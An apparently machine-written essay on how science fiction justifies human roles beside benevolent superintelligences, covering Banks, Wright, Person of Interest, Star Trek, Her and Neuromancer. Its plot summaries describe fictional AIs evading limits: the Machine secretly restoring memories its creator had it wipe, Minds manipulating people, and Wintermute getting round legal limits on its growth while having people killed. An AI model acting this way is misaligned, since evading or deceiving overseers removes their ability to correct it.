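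The main plot of *Excession* (1996) barely needs humans. An informal group of Minds runs it, and Fetlińska judged the newly recruited human agent, Ulver Seich, "utterly irrelevant" to it. She suggested that one reason for having humans in the novel at all is that readers would feel too estranged without them. One man, Byr Genar-Hofoen, does matter, because a huge ship called the Sleeper Service agrees to help only if he comes aboard to meet his former lover, who withdrew to the ship forty years earlier after he was unfaithful. He has no special skill. The ship wants him there only because it blames itself for what happened and hopes to reconcile the couple, so the Minds can't send an avatar in his place.

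### The soldier who may use force

John C. Wright's *Golden Age* trilogy (2002–2003) replaces these motives with a rule that its superintelligences, called Sophotechs, may not use force themselves. They help run a rich and very free society spread across the solar system in the far future. When somebody has to fight, they rely on Atkins, a soldier older than they are, who long ago agreed to give up his human rights for the purposes of war.

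With a rule like this, Wright doesn't have to pretend that a human is better at the work. The Sophotechs could surely design a deadlier soldier than Atkins, but if they built a robot and sent it out to kill, they would be using force indirectly. The legal bar therefore answers the question about doubles more clearly than talent or deniability does.

Leaving the killing to Atkins gives a human control over only the last step. The Sophotechs can find the enemy, design the weapons and predict what Atkins will do with them. If he then does what they expect, the machines have done everything except pull the trigger. Human control would matter only if Atkins could review the plan and refuse, and he has signed away much of his freedom to do that.

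In a later story, "The Far End of History", Wright followed the rule against machines killing to an ugly conclusion. Over a very long time, the machines fill whole worlds with copies of Atkins to distract an enemy, who tortures and exterminates the copies. Because the machines may not kill, they have a reason to produce as many people as they need to kill for them. The original citizens remain comfortable and keep all their rights.

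### A machine that gives only a number

In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), created by Jonathan Nolan, a reclusive programmer named Harold Finch builds a surveillance system called the Machine for the United States government after the attacks of September 2001. It reads email, listens to phone calls, watches through cameras and can detect that somebody will soon be involved in a murder. It gives Finch only that person's Social Security number, without indicating whether the person will be the victim or the killer, so he hires John Reese, a former CIA officer, to follow these people and find out.

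Finch deliberately designed the Machine to give officials only a number, so that they can't use it to read a rival's email and somebody has to investigate before anyone acts. Reese therefore has to use his own judgement about the person the number belongs to. The limit also gives the producers a new mystery every week. It is a capability ceiling with a fairly good explanation, like the rules that Dragon's inventor imposed on her in *Worm*.

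The Machine finds other ways to use people. Finch also makes it delete its memories every night, because he fears what it could become if it kept them. The second season reveals that it has invented a businessman, founded a company in his name and hired clerks to type its memories back in from printouts. The clerks don't know whom they work for. Their work is essential but requires no judgement, and the Machine would not need them if Finch let it keep its memories.

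Hints also leave more power with the machine than they seem to. The Machine decides which numbers to send and when, and Reese almost always acts on them. In the third season it sends the number of a congressman who is about to help launch Samaritan, a rival surveillance system. Finch's team suspects that the Machine wants them to kill him. They refuse, the congressman lives, and Samaritan goes online and hunts them. The episode shows that a hint can amount to an order, but the human decision still matters because the team disobeys and suffers greatly as a result.

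### Widgets, gadgets and the cost of a human

All of these stories assume that a superintelligence needs some special reason to employ a person, but economic theory suggests that it may not. One commenter under *Amputation of Destiny* argued that advanced AIs would keep humans around because trade is worthwhile even when one side is better at making everything. Economists call this principle comparative advantage. The commenter credited it to Adam Smith, but economists usually credit David Ricardo, who explained it in 1817 using the example of England and Portugal trading cloth and wine.

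Another commenter gave an example in which a Mind can make either 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one widget or one gadget. The Mind is better at both, but it gives up two gadgets for every widget it makes, while the human gives up only one. If the human makes a widget and sells it to the Mind for one and a half gadgets, he ends up with half a gadget more than he could have made himself, and the Mind saves half a gadget. Any price between one and two gadgets leaves both better off.

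This works even if the Mind is a million times better at everything, as long as it is relatively worse at something. But the gain in the example is small. The Mind makes half a gadget in about two hours, so a year of human labour saves it about two hours' work.

The second commenter gave these numbers to show where the argument fails. The argument treats the Mind's time as the only thing in short supply, but a human also needs food, energy and space. If the Mind's owner can use those resources to run more Mind instead, the human has to produce more than the extra machinery would. The table compares the two uses, with human upkeep measured against what one Mind consumes in a year.

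| Yearly upkeep of one human, as a share of a Mind's yearly resources | Widgets a Mind could make with the same resources | Widgets the human makes |
|---|---|---|
| One five-thousandth | 0.2 | 1 |
| One thousandth | 1 | 1 |
| One hundredth | 10 | 1 |
| The same as a Mind | 1,000 | 1 |

The human produces enough to cover his upkeep only if that upkeep takes less than a thousandth of the resources the Mind uses. His wages lead to the same limit, because nobody will pay more than two gadgets for his widget when a Mind could make one in the time it takes to make two gadgets, a little under nine hours. If his upkeep for the year takes more resources than the Mind uses in those nine hours, he can't earn enough to live on. Trade would still help someone who already owned land and food, because he wouldn't have to buy his upkeep out of his wages.

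Ricardo's version avoids this problem because neither country can turn the other's food supply into more workers of its own. Minds might be able to do something like that, since they can build more Minds.

The threshold of a thousandth comes from invented numbers, and a real superintelligence might have a much larger lead over humans. In *Consider Phlebas*, a Mind weighs around 15,000 tonnes. If matter were the only scarce resource and a Mind did the work of a billion people, a human would have to weigh less than fifteen grams to be worth keeping for their labour.

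The Culture has so much matter and energy that nobody needs to justify what a human eats. But the same abundance removes the reason to trade with humans, because there are no shortages for their labor to relieve. In his essay, Banks assumed that machines too simple to be conscious could do any job. Where a factory benefits from intelligent supervision, the Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to suit how many people want to do it. The Culture provides work as an amenity for its citizens.

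Wright's trilogy is closer to the economists' case. Sophotechs have limited attention, computing time serves as money, and people can earn some of it by doing very specialised jobs for far less than a machine would charge. Most citizens live comfortably because goods are cheap and they own property or patents, which never expire. Those who own nothing and sell nothing can starve. One character ends up in this position after spending everything on the computing needed to maintain a delusion that he is someone else.

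Even where comparative advantage works, it is little use to a novelist. It can give a person a wage, but a man who saves a Mind two hours a year makes no decision that anyone would want to read about. Humans have a much stronger position when the buyer specifically wants a human to do the work. People still watch human chess players, although computers have played better for decades, and making computers stronger doesn't make their games a substitute. Gurgeh's victory over the emperor is valuable for a similar reason. However many resources a Mind has, it could pass its own victory off as a human one only by cheating.

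## Powerful machines that choose not to interfere

A Mind that blackmails a game player into visiting an empire has at least decided to do something about the empire. In other stories a powerful being sees a disaster coming, could easily stop it, and holds back on principle. Suppose a kind and very capable ship is orbiting a city where plague has broken out. The writer needs readers to accept three claims at once:

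- The ship can stop the plague.
- The ship wants to stop the plague.
- The plague kills half the city.

It is hard to believe that a ship can stop a plague, wants to stop it, and doesn't, though any two of these go together easily. A writer who gives the ship poor medicine removes its ability to help. A non-interference code, which is a rule or principle against helping or steering weaker beings, leaves that ability intact. The ship still wants to stop the plague but wants something else more, and the code is only as convincing as that stronger motive.

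### What the machine wants more

The Minds in Banks's *Excession* can read human brains without permission, but nearly all of them refuse to, because they put respect for people's choices above knowing what people think. One ship, the Grey Area, reads them anyway to find people who have taken part in genocide. It searches the memories of one old man, finds what he did, and makes him dream his victims' suffering until he dies.

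Other ships despise the Grey Area and have an obscene nickname for it, but they don't arrest it. According to Banks, the Culture enforces its manners by not speaking to offenders, not inviting them to parties and publishing sarcastic anonymous articles about them, and the ships treat the Grey Area in much the same way.

The taboo on reading minds is useful to a novelist. If Minds read brains freely, no spy or citizen could keep a secret, and a ship would know what a man would agree to before asking him. The taboo also does harm, because people who have got away with mass murder will usually remain unpunished.

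Stanisław Lem's comic story "Altruizine", in the collection translated as *The Cyberiad* (1974), gives a different reason for not interfering, which is that help backfires. Klapaucius, a robot inventor, looks for a civilisation at the Highest Possible Level of Development, which ought to be capable of anything. According to the *Cyberiad* page on the fan wiki All The Tropes, he finds near-omnipotent beings who do nothing all day because they have realised that trying is pointless. They explain that nobody can force happiness on a civilisation, which has to struggle through building a society itself.

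In the story, a hermit named Bonhomius then tries to make everyone happy by testing a drug, Altruizine, on human beings. According to its label, reproduced in a page of quotations titled *quotes altruism pharmacology*, the drug copies one person's feelings and sensations into everyone within fifty yards. This is supposed to make neighbours wish each other well and rush to help anyone in pain, so as to spare themselves. But if a man in a crowd has a toothache, everyone around him feels it too, and they can end their own pain faster by chasing him away than by finding him a dentist. The experiment causes enormous misery.

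Lem's joke is an argument against grand schemes for making people happy, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. We can learn little from a shared toothache about whether a nearly omnipotent civilisation could provide clean water without causing a riot. In another of Lem's stories, Klapaucius himself accepts that one can ease life's cares to some extent, see that justice is done and rekindle dying suns, and objects only to programming happiness. So the ship above the plague city could agree with everything he says there and still hand out the cure.

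In *Star Trek*, humans and their allies are in the position that a superintelligence would occupy, and they restrain themselves with a rule called the Prime Directive. It forbids officers of Starfleet, which explores space for a federation of planets, from interfering with the natural development of other civilisations. On planets that haven't discovered faster-than-light travel, officers may not reveal who they are or even mention that other worlds exist.

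Any starship captain could make himself king of a planet where people fight with swords. Each captain is likely to trust his own good intentions more than his colleagues', and a flat rule against interfering saves them from having to judge one another. The episode "Patterns of Force" (1968) shows what they fear. A Federation historian gives a planet a government modelled on Nazi Germany, hoping for the efficiency without the cruelty, but the government turns to genocide too.

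Such a rule restrains only those who accept it. In the original series episode "A Private Little War" (1968), the Federation's rivals, the Klingons, arm one side in a planet's war. Captain James Kirk of the Enterprise responds by giving the other side the same weapons, and an arms race begins. A Mind might sincerely want to stay out of a war but feel it had to join once another Mind had taken a side.

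The Eschaton, in Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), is a superhuman AI that emerged in the twenty-first century and moved most of humanity to planets around other stars. Since then it has largely left people alone, but to protect itself it forbids anyone to tamper with its past and destroys those who try. Faster-than-light ships in the novel can also travel through time, so somebody could otherwise go back and prevent the Eschaton from ever existing.

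In the novel, a backward empire called the New Republic sends a fleet to rescue one of its colonies, on a route through time that brings it dangerously close to breaking the rule. An engineer secretly working for the Eschaton sabotages the plan. Meanwhile the colony falls apart because visitors from space are granting its people's wishes in exchange for stories, and the Eschaton does not intervene.

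Stross's Eschaton is powerful and present in the plot yet no help to anyone in trouble, and its motive is easy to understand. But Stross partly avoids the puzzle, because the Eschaton doesn't seem to care very much whether the colonists are happy. Self-protection would explain a benevolent machine's refusal to help only if helping put it in danger, which curing a plague rarely would.

### Captain Kirk and the computer that looked after everyone

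The first episode to mention the Prime Directive also has a machine that cares for a whole society. In "The Return of the Archons", which NBC broadcast on 9 February 1967, the Enterprise visits the planet Beta III to find out what happened to the Archon, a ship that disappeared there nearly a hundred years before. The inhabitants live much like people on nineteenth-century Earth. They are placid and friendly except during the Festival, a night when they smash things and attack each other. Everyone belongs to "the Body" and obeys a ruler called Landru, whom they never meet. Hooded Lawgivers take away anyone who resists, and Landru takes control of that person's mind, as happens to the Enterprise's doctor.

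Members of a small underground tell Kirk that Landru saved their ancestors from war and anarchy six thousand years earlier and gave them a simpler technology. Kirk and his first officer, Spock, blast through a wall and find a computer. The real Landru programmed it before he died, and it has been looking after the planet ever since.

When Kirk proposes to destroy the machine, Spock starts to remind him of "our Prime Directive of non-interference". Kirk interrupts, "That refers to a living, growing culture". He then tells the computer, whose purpose is the good of the Body, that it has destroyed the people's creativity by taking away their free will. He argues that it is therefore harming the Body and ought to destroy itself. The computer breaks down and complies. Kirk leaves a team behind to help the inhabitants become more human, and one of its members soon reports with satisfaction that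 there have already been several domestic quarrels and a couple of serious fights.

Kirk had a simpler excuse in self-defence, because the computer was attacking the Enterprise with heat beams and the ship would have crashed within twelve hours. Self-defence would have justified switching off the beams by whatever means worked, but not remaking the society afterwards. Kirk needed his exception about living cultures to justify that. The exception is dangerous because it lets the visitor with the weapons decide which cultures count as alive, and the Prime Directive exists to stop him from making that sort of decision.

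A better argument for Kirk is that people can't agree to a computer's rule while it controls their minds, so leaving them alone would not have respected their choice. The only inhabitants able to object, the underground, did so. This argument would support freeing everyone's mind and then asking what they wanted. Some might have chosen to keep the peace but give up the mind control and the Festival.

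The episode doesn't offer them that option, because peace and mind control come from the same machine and disappear together. A computer that had ended the planet's wars and left everyone free to think would have been much harder to talk into destroying itself. The plot therefore makes the case against a caring machine look stronger than it is. The series reused the plot later the same year in "The Apple", where Kirk destroys Vaal, a machine that looks after a small tribe, despite the same objection from Spock.

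### The same problem in theology

Religious thinkers struggled with a version of the three claims many centuries before science fiction existed. Their attempts to explain why a good and all-powerful God permits suffering are called theodicy. Readers of the Culture novels have noticed the resemblance, and Yudkowsky compared the Minds to Aslan, the divine lion of C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Two of the traditional answers recur in science fiction.

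The free-will answer is that people can't make meaningful choices unless they are able to choose badly. If God stopped every blow before it landed, nobody would really be choosing between kindness and cruelty. The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected in 1955 that an all-powerful God could have created people who always freely chose well. This objection doesn't apply to a superintelligence, because it didn't create people and isn't responsible for their characters.

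Another difficulty is that the free-will answer covers only harms that people choose to do, not plagues. It also protects the murderer's choice over that of the victim, who presumably would have chosen to live. A machine can sometimes protect victims and still leave the murderer most of his freedom. The Culture's slap-drone stops a murderer from killing again but otherwise lets him think, feel and do as he likes. If that limit on his freedom is acceptable after the first murder, it is not obvious why respecting his freedom required allowing that murder.

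The soul-making answer, which the philosopher John Hick developed in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), holds that suffering helps people become better. Hick thought critics of religion wrongly pictured God as a pet owner whose only job is to make the cage comfortable. He argued that courage and compassion develop in a world with real dangers, and that God must stay somewhat hidden so that people can come to him freely. Lem's idle beings make the first half of this argument when they insist that a society must struggle. Starfleet's landing parties do something like the second half when they disguise themselves in local clothes.

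Soul-making is a weaker defense of a machine's restraint than it seems. An infant who dies of plague has no time to learn courage. Hick answered this problem by supposing that people keep developing after death, but a ship in orbit can't promise that. People become patient and brave by raising children, climbing mountains and learning the violin, and these would be just as hard if the ship cured diseases.

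A believer may reasonably stop explaining when he reaches God's nature, because nobody designed God, but a machine's nature can also be explained by its makers' choices. Banks wrote that the Culture designs its AIs, within broad limits, to want to live, to experience things, to understand and to enjoy their own thoughts. Fetlińska quoted a passage from *Look to Windward* about why nobody should build a greater mind that loathes its makers, and argued that human-like feelings lead the Minds to respect and look after people. So someone decided, at least roughly, what a Mind would care about, even if for most of the Culture's history the designer was another AI.

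When such a machine lets a plague spread, we can ask why its makers didn't build one that cures plagues and stays out of elections. Free will may be a good reason to stay out of elections, but it doesn't justify letting people die of plague. Defenders of God often have to explain the whole world at once, but a machine's designers can decide separately for each kind of harm whether it should intervene, so they owe a reason for each kind they told it to ignore.

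The makers have one reason for restraint that God lacks, since their machine might be wrong. Unlike an all-knowing being, a superintelligence could misjudge the effects of a cure or misunderstand what people want, so its makers might sensibly prefer it to do too little rather than too much. This makes the fear of backfire the most defensible reason the fiction gives, and it would also allow the machine to do more as its record improved.

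Some believers answer that God's reasons are beyond human understanding. A superintelligence could say the same of its own reasons, and it might be right, but its makers couldn't tell it from a machine that didn't care.

### Whether the code holds when the plot doesn't need it

A reader can test a non-interference code by checking whether the powerful being also follows it when the plot doesn't require restraint. The useful scenes are minor ones where helping would not spoil the story, and ones where a rescue would be emotionally satisfying but would break the code.

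*Star Trek: The Next Generation* handles non-interference badly. In "Pen Pals" (1989), Data answers radio messages from a little girl whose planet is about to break apart, and the officers discuss whether the Prime Directive requires them to let everyone there die. Then Picard hears the girl's voice and decides that her messages are a call for help. The crew saves the planet and erases her memory of them. In "Homeward" (1994), another planet is losing its atmosphere and Picard is prepared to watch its people die, but one man smuggles a village aboard without permission. The episode reveals that Starfleet has let sixty races die out rather than interfere.

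The code applies equally to both planets, but Picard heard the girl speak, while the people in "Homeward" had no radio to ask for help. Hearing her gives an audience good reason to want her saved, but it does little to justify a different result.

In "The Drumhead" (1991), a hostile admiral accuses Picard of having violated the Prime Directive nine times since he took command of the Enterprise, and he replies that his reports explain the circumstances. Captains are seldom punished for breaking the rule. In *Star Trek: Voyager*, a secret order lets captains ignore the Prime Directive to destroy a particle dangerous to spacefaring civilisations. So Starfleet will interfere if it is in danger itself. The Eschaton follows much the same policy and states it more openly.

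Some of this unevenness arose because many writers worked on *Star Trek* over several decades. Some of it is realistic, because real officers bend rules when they feel sorry for someone. A Mind would have less excuse, since it can consider the precedent in a fraction of a second and doesn't need to hear a child's voice to know that she exists.

Banks's taboo on mind-reading is more convincing as a principle, because the other ships dislike the Grey Area's company even when nothing in the plot depends on their disapproval. In *Look to Windward*, a Mind lets the people it looks after go rafting on lava, including some who keep no recorded copy of their minds and could not be brought back if they died. The war plot doesn't depend on the rafting, so the Mind's restraint looks like a real principle about risks that adults take for themselves.

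Outside the Culture, the principle gets much weaker. In *Excession*, as Fetlińska explained, a group of Minds manipulates the Affront, a cruel and warlike species, into attempting a siege. The Minds want an excuse for a war they consider morally necessary. A Mind won't read an Affront officer's thoughts, but it will arrange what he sees and let him draw the wrong conclusion. So the taboo on mind-reading predicts the Minds' behaviour quite well, but the respect for choice supposedly behind it doesn't.

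The Eschaton's desire to protect itself explains why it strikes only when it does, but explains less well why it is so mild the rest of the time. A machine that cared only about its own safety might have stopped people from building faster-than-light ships altogether, which would have left the novel without a fleet.

### What consistent restraint would look like

Even if the reasons fiction gives are bad, a good superintelligence might not interfere constantly. People want to run their own lives, even after somebody proves that they are running them badly. A machine that corrected every mistake could become an unelected government, even if people welcomed each correction. Its errors could also reach everybody at once, while a bad king ruins only his own country. The robots in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" have no restraint, and few readers would want to be the people they protect.

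The history of war and colonialism also seems to support restraint. Later writers connected the Prime Directive with the Vietnam War and with the wish to imagine a civilisation that had outgrown colonialism. Joseph Norman's doctoral thesis, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, which argues that the Culture isn't an empire, cites the novelist Ken MacLeod's account that Banks also opposed every war Britain fought in his lifetime except NATO's war over Kosovo. Banks's Culture doesn't encourage immigration, because that would look too much like colonialism in disguise. Contact prefers to help other civilisations develop their own potential, without taking their best people or turning those civilisations into small copies of the Culture.

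In "Symbiosis" (1988), Picard claims that whenever humans have interfered with a less developed civilisation, the results have been disastrous, however good their intentions. But the empires we know about usually wanted land, labour or minerals, and understood the people they ruled rather poorly. Their record is strong evidence against trusting greedy and ignorant rulers who claim to be kind, but much weaker evidence about a machine that really is kind and understands people better than they understand themselves. It still gives people a reason to doubt any machine that claims these qualities.

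If a machine holds back out of respect for people's choices, it should tell them what it can do. A good doctor accepts a competent adult's refusal of a blood transfusion, but only after explaining that transfusions exist. Star Trek's Prime Directive prevents this conversation on most planets, so the people there never get to accept or refuse a starship's help.

In "Dear Doctor", an episode of the prequel series *Star Trek: Enterprise* (2001–2005), people from a planet with a deadly disease ask the crew for a cure. The ship's doctor finds one, but he and the captain withhold it against the dying people's clear wishes, partly because curing them might hold back another species on the same planet. "First Contact", a 1991 episode of *The Next Generation*, handles the matter better. Picard introduces himself to the leader of a planet that is about to achieve faster-than-light travel, and leaves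 when the leader decides that his society isn't ready and asks the Enterprise to go. The episode's weakness is that nobody else on the planet learns there was a decision to make.

Hidden help has problems too. In the *Star Trek: Discovery* episode "Whistlespeak" (2024), a more advanced people installed five weather towers on a dry planet and disguised them as mountains so that their help would go unnoticed. Four have failed. The inhabitants, who need the last one for rain, have built a religion around the towers and try to keep the rain coming with human sacrifice. Captain Michael Burnham breaks the Prime Directive to save a friend from the ritual, and argues that the inhabitants will die out unless they learn to maintain the tower. The builders would have done less damage if they had left instructions for maintaining the towers.

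A consistent code would also forbid steering people indirectly. A machine that promised not to use force, but arranged the news, elections and chance meetings so that people did what it wanted, would be interfering as much as if it had forced them. The machine should be able to name its exceptions in advance. For example, it could say that it will stop a plague that threatens a whole city but won't stop anyone from climbing in bad weather. People could then debate that rule, vote on it and check later whether the machine had followed it. Picard's decision to save the girl because he heard her voice is kinder than his own rule, but people on other planets couldn't have relied on him to make the same exception.

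Such restraint would sometimes deprive the machine, or its friends, of something they badly wanted. In Banks's notes on the Culture, for example, ships and habitats voted separately before the Idiran war on whether to fight, and the minority that voted against declared itself neutral. Many of them never rejoined after the war, because the majority would not promise to give up force. This Peace faction still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. Banks wrote about it in a few sentences and set his novels among the Minds that kept the option of interfering.

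## Stories in which the benevolent machines leave

In a departure ending, the benevolent machines leave, fall silent or pass to another plane of existence, and the humans carry on alone. They can't appeal for help, as they could to a machine that stayed in orbit and refused to intervene. This ending is easy to add because it usually comes in the last few minutes or pages, when the machine has already done its part in the story. But the writer has to explain why a machine that has always wished people well would abandon them.

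### How the operating systems go

The operating systems in *Her* leave after changes that Theodore is slow to understand. In Jonze's screenplay, as copied in Scrite's *Her Script* (2024), an early sign comes at a picnic with Theodore's colleague Paul and Paul's girlfriend. Samantha tells them that she used to worry about not having a body but now loves not having one, because she can be everywhere at once and isn't stuck in something "that's inevitably going to die". The humans laugh awkwardly and she apologises.

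Theodore then takes Samantha to a cabin in the snow. One morning she introduces him to Alan Watts, a philosopher who died in the 1970s. A group of operating systems has rebuilt Watts from his writings and made him hyper-intelligent. He and Samantha have been holding a few dozen conversations at the same time, partly about feelings that no words describe. She admits that she is changing faster and that this unsettles her. Then she asks whether Theodore would mind if she spoke to Watts "post-verbally". He hears tones and static, takes out his earpiece and goes for a walk.

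Back at the office, Theodore is struggling with a physics book when his device reports that it can't find an operating system. He runs into the street, falls, and reaches the steps of a subway station, where Samantha calls him. She had shut down for an upgrade that she and some other systems wrote, which lets them think without using matter. Theodore watches the crowd go by and asks whether she is talking to anyone else. She is talking to 8,316 others, humans and operating systems, and she is in love with 641 others, all within the last few weeks. Sci-fi Interfaces' *A review of OS1 in Spike Jonze’s Her (1/8)* (2014) gives both numbers.

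Soon afterwards she asks Theodore to lie down with her and tells him that all the operating systems are leaving. She compares their life together to a book she deeply loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost infinite, and says she lives in those spaces. She says it would be hard to explain where she is going, but asks him to come and find her if he ever gets there.

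Theodore knocks on the door of his friend Amy, whose operating system has also left. He dictates a letter to his former wife, Catherine, apologising for everything he needed her to be. He and Amy sit on the roof of their building, and she rests her head on his shoulder as the sun comes up.

Because all the operating systems leave at once, Theodore and Amy, both lonely, lose the same thing on the same night and have a reason to turn to each other. If Samantha alone had left, it would have been an ordinary break-up. Theodore could have installed another operating system, and Amy would still have been happy with hers. The departure also spares Theodore from choosing how much of his life to spend with a tired and unhappy friend when someone endlessly charming is always available. Many people might face that choice if such machines existed.

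Samantha's departure also spares Jonze from writing a character who has outgrown language. The static in the cabin is as close as the audience gets to hearing her think. This roughly follows Vinge's advice to keep such minds offstage.

The film doesn't explain why the company that sold Samantha can't sell a new one the next morning. The artist Cécile B. Evans, writing in Spike Art Magazine, relayed a complaint that this company, Element, appears in an advertisement and then almost vanishes from the story. Element presumably still has the program that Theodore installed, so he may be without a superintelligent companion only until the next release.

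### What it would cost to keep Theodore

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2013), who has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, admired *Her* and called its lovable software a breakthrough for the cinema. He thought Samantha would be believable in about 2029, but that she improved too quickly. He estimated that an AI at her level would roughly double in capability each year, whereas she improves much more than that in what seems to be a year or less.

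Kurzweil then accepted the speed for the sake of argument but still found Samantha's explanation for leaving unconvincing. If the machines are growing so quickly, their human relationships need a smaller and smaller share of their ability. By the end, Samantha could keep hers going with "a trivial portion of her capacity". She started as Theodore's administrative assistant and therapist, and he still needs both. Kurzweil conceded that her exit makes a satisfying ending because it lets Theodore pursue a "real girl".

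The film's numbers support him. On the subway steps, Samantha is holding 8,317 conversations, including the one with Theodore. If she divides her capacity equally among them and does nothing else, Theodore gets about 0.012 per cent of it, equivalent to about seven seconds of a person's sixteen-hour waking day.

If her capacity then doubles ten times while a conversation with Theodore takes the same effort, his share shrinks by a factor of 1,024. It becomes roughly one part in eight and a half million, or about seven thousandths of a second of that person's day. Ten doublings would take ten years at Kurzweil's rate, but Samantha seems to grow much faster.

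The equal split is a guess, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If she ignored everyone except Theodore and the 641 others she loves, his share would be about 0.16 per cent at first and about one part in 660,000 after ten doublings. She is also writing music and software, so his real share is probably smaller.

The calculation would fail if love always took up the same proportion of the lover's mind. Samantha denies that it does when she tells Theodore, on the subway steps, that the heart isn't a box that gets filled up and that loving hundreds of others makes her love him more. This is much the same argument as Kurzweil's, and she makes it a few scenes before she leaves.

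### Why she might go anyway

Samantha asks Theodore to let her go because she needs it. She never says that the machines are leaving for the humans' good, though a defender of the ending could suppose so. Theodore does write an honest letter and find company afterwards, but The New Atlantis doubted that he was better off or wiser, since the neighbour he turns to is only slightly less of a mess than he is. Leaving would also be a strange way to help, because some users must be bedridden or close to despair, and every user loses a companion at about the same time. A helper who thought people had become too dependent would probably withdraw gradually and make exceptions.

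Perhaps the machines' interests have changed. Evans was surprised that Samantha leaves Theodore instead of trying to destroy him, as computers in such films usually do, and suggested that a higher consciousness may not be as obsessed with us as we are with it. This answers Kurzweil's point better, because people often don't do things they have time for. Many could spare seven seconds a day for an old hobby and don't. But Samantha hasn't lost interest in Theodore. She tells him that she loves him and would like to stay in his book, and people who feel that way usually keep in touch.

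Samantha's image of the book also suggests that conversation has become unbearably slow for her. If she now thinks a million times faster than a human, a two-second pause from Theodore lasts about twenty-three days for her. That would be torture if the wait took her full attention, but she can hold thousands of other conversations in the meantime, much as someone playing chess by post does other things between moves.

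Hanson noticed that the machines refuse to leave copies behind, and there is a better case against doing so. A copy of Samantha as she is at the end would presumably want to leave too. A copy from the day of the picnic would be happy to stay, but it would soon outgrow Theodore unless someone stopped it from growing, which would leave him with a deliberately stunted girlfriend. Watts supports this reading in the cabin. According to Samantha, he thinks that none of us are the same as we were a moment ago, and that trying to be is too painful.

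Kurzweil, though, asked for a little of the real Samantha's attention, not a copy. The New Atlantis thought that to continue with Theodore she would have to pretend to be something she isn't, but adults talk to small children without claiming to be small. One could also object that a tiny part of her, cut off so that it can chat in English about his day, would be a puppet. But Theodore already knows she is talking to 8,316 others, so she could tell him how little of her he would be getting and let him decide.

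The film gives most support to the idea that Samantha has changed. "This is who I am now," she tells Theodore. But it never shows why the new Samantha can't call him, and she can still use a phone after the upgrade, because she calls him right after it. Her reason sounds true because humans give it when they break up, but Samantha isn't limited to one body and a few free evenings as a human is. This may not have bothered Jonze, who in WGBH's *Spike Jonze Opens His Heart for Her* (2013) called the film "so emotional" and thought that intellectual questions about it were "only half the story".

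### Subliming

In the Culture novels, old civilisations regularly leave the material universe, or Sublime, much as people retire. *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) takes place in the last days before a people called the Gzilt go. Kurzweil Library's *‘The future might be a hoot’* (2013), a notice of an interview that Banks gave to The Atlantic, described their destination as a much more complex and interesting existence and reported that Banks distinguished Subliming from the Singularity. The difference is fairly clear in the novels, where the Gzilt choose to Sublime, set a date and go themselves, whereas the Singularity happens to a society when its machines outgrow it.

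Banks also built a plot around Subliming. In SFX's *Iain M Banks Interview*, he explained that "the whole Subliming thing seemed to call for an ancient secret", so he brought in the oldest person in the Culture, who links the Gzilt to the Culture's beginnings. The secret concerns whether Gzilt civilisation rests on a lie. Duck of Minerva described the resulting puzzle as whether to tell an entire people the truth just as they are about to leave, and the date of their departure gives everyone in the book a deadline.

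Leaving also gives some of those who depart an excuse to behave badly. *The Hydrogen Sonata by Iain M. Banks* (2015), a review of the novel, describes Gzilt officers who kill thousands of fellow citizens a few days before those citizens would have begun to live forever. Their excuse is that they are following orders and that soon none of it will matter. Someone about to leave for good has less reason to treat the people who stay well. Writers who send kind machines away seldom consider this, and in *Her*, Samantha's affection seems unaffected by her departure.

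Readers have been more critical of Subliming. If Minds can design Minds, each generation could be cleverer than the last, and the novels would soon contain characters too intelligent for any novelist to write. In the discussion under *Amputation of Destiny*, one commenter called Subliming "a big literary dodge" of this problem and thought it made no sense as a plot device or an explanation. Another cheerfully agreed, because Banks had only a human brain to imagine superintelligences with, and added that Subliming also removes the nearly omnipotent elder civilisations that should otherwise still be around. One reader who disliked Subliming accepted the zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep* because Vinge announces the device at the start and doesn't try to rationalise it.

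Yudkowsky, who wrote the post, complained instead that Banks had added Subliming later and that it made nonsense of the early books. If becoming more intelligent was so easy, he asked, why didn't the Culture or the Idirans do it to win their war? A commenter replied that Subliming wouldn't help anyone win a war, because those who Sublime stop caring about this universe. That reasonably explains why neither side Sublimed to win, but not why the Culture couldn't build much cleverer Minds that stopped just short of Subliming.

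*Look to Windward* offers a partial answer. In the novel, an AI built without any of its makers' cultural traits Sublimes almost as soon as it is switched on. The Minds that stay have quirks and attachments, which would explain why the Minds that readers meet are fond of people. Subliming is therefore more than a dodge, since it connects the Minds' kindness with their presence. This still leaves open how clever a fond and quirky Mind could become.

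### Mike stops talking

Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) gives its machine no motive for leaving. The Moon is a penal colony that sends grain to Earth. Its central computer has become conscious because the authorities kept adding hardware to it. The technician Manuel Davis discovers this and calls it Mike. Mike joins a revolution largely for the company. He calculates its chances, plays its invented leader, Adam Selene, over the telephone, and aims the catapult that throws rocks at Earth. After the Moon wins, the computer still works, but Mike no longer answers Manuel. Manuel suspects that the bombing cut off too many of Mike's outlying parts, and he ends the book asking God whether a computer is one of His creatures.

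The accident is plausible and doesn't change Mike's character, but it comes at a convenient time for the plot. A revolution run by a computer would naturally end with the computer in charge, and Heinlein's colonists want every government to leave them alone. With Mike gone, they have to make their own rules, and Manuel doesn't much like the results. A reader might also ask why people couldn't bring Mike's mind back by adding hardware, since that was how it first appeared.

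### A merger that changes nothing

William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) ends with an AI gaining power. The AI, Wintermute, hires a burnt-out hacker called Case to help it get round the legal limits on its growth and merge with another AI, Neuromancer. It has people killed in the process, so it is hardly benevolent. Afterwards the merged being tells Case that it has become the whole matrix, the worldwide computer network. When he asks whether it runs the world now, it replies, "Things aren't different. Things are things." It has picked up signals from another of its kind in the Centauri system and now has someone else to talk to. Case goes back to work.

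The idea that the machine has found better company works well in *Neuromancer* because the machine never claimed to love Case, but it is less convincing in *Her* because Samantha does love Theodore.

### What the humans are left with

These endings leave people in different positions. Theodore loses his companion but still has a plain text program to take down his letter to Catherine. The colonists in Heinlein's novel still have the machine that was Mike, and Manuel can keep hoping that Mike will answer one day. Lem's Golem XIV also falls silent. In some stories the robots left centuries before the plot begins, so nobody alive remembers them.

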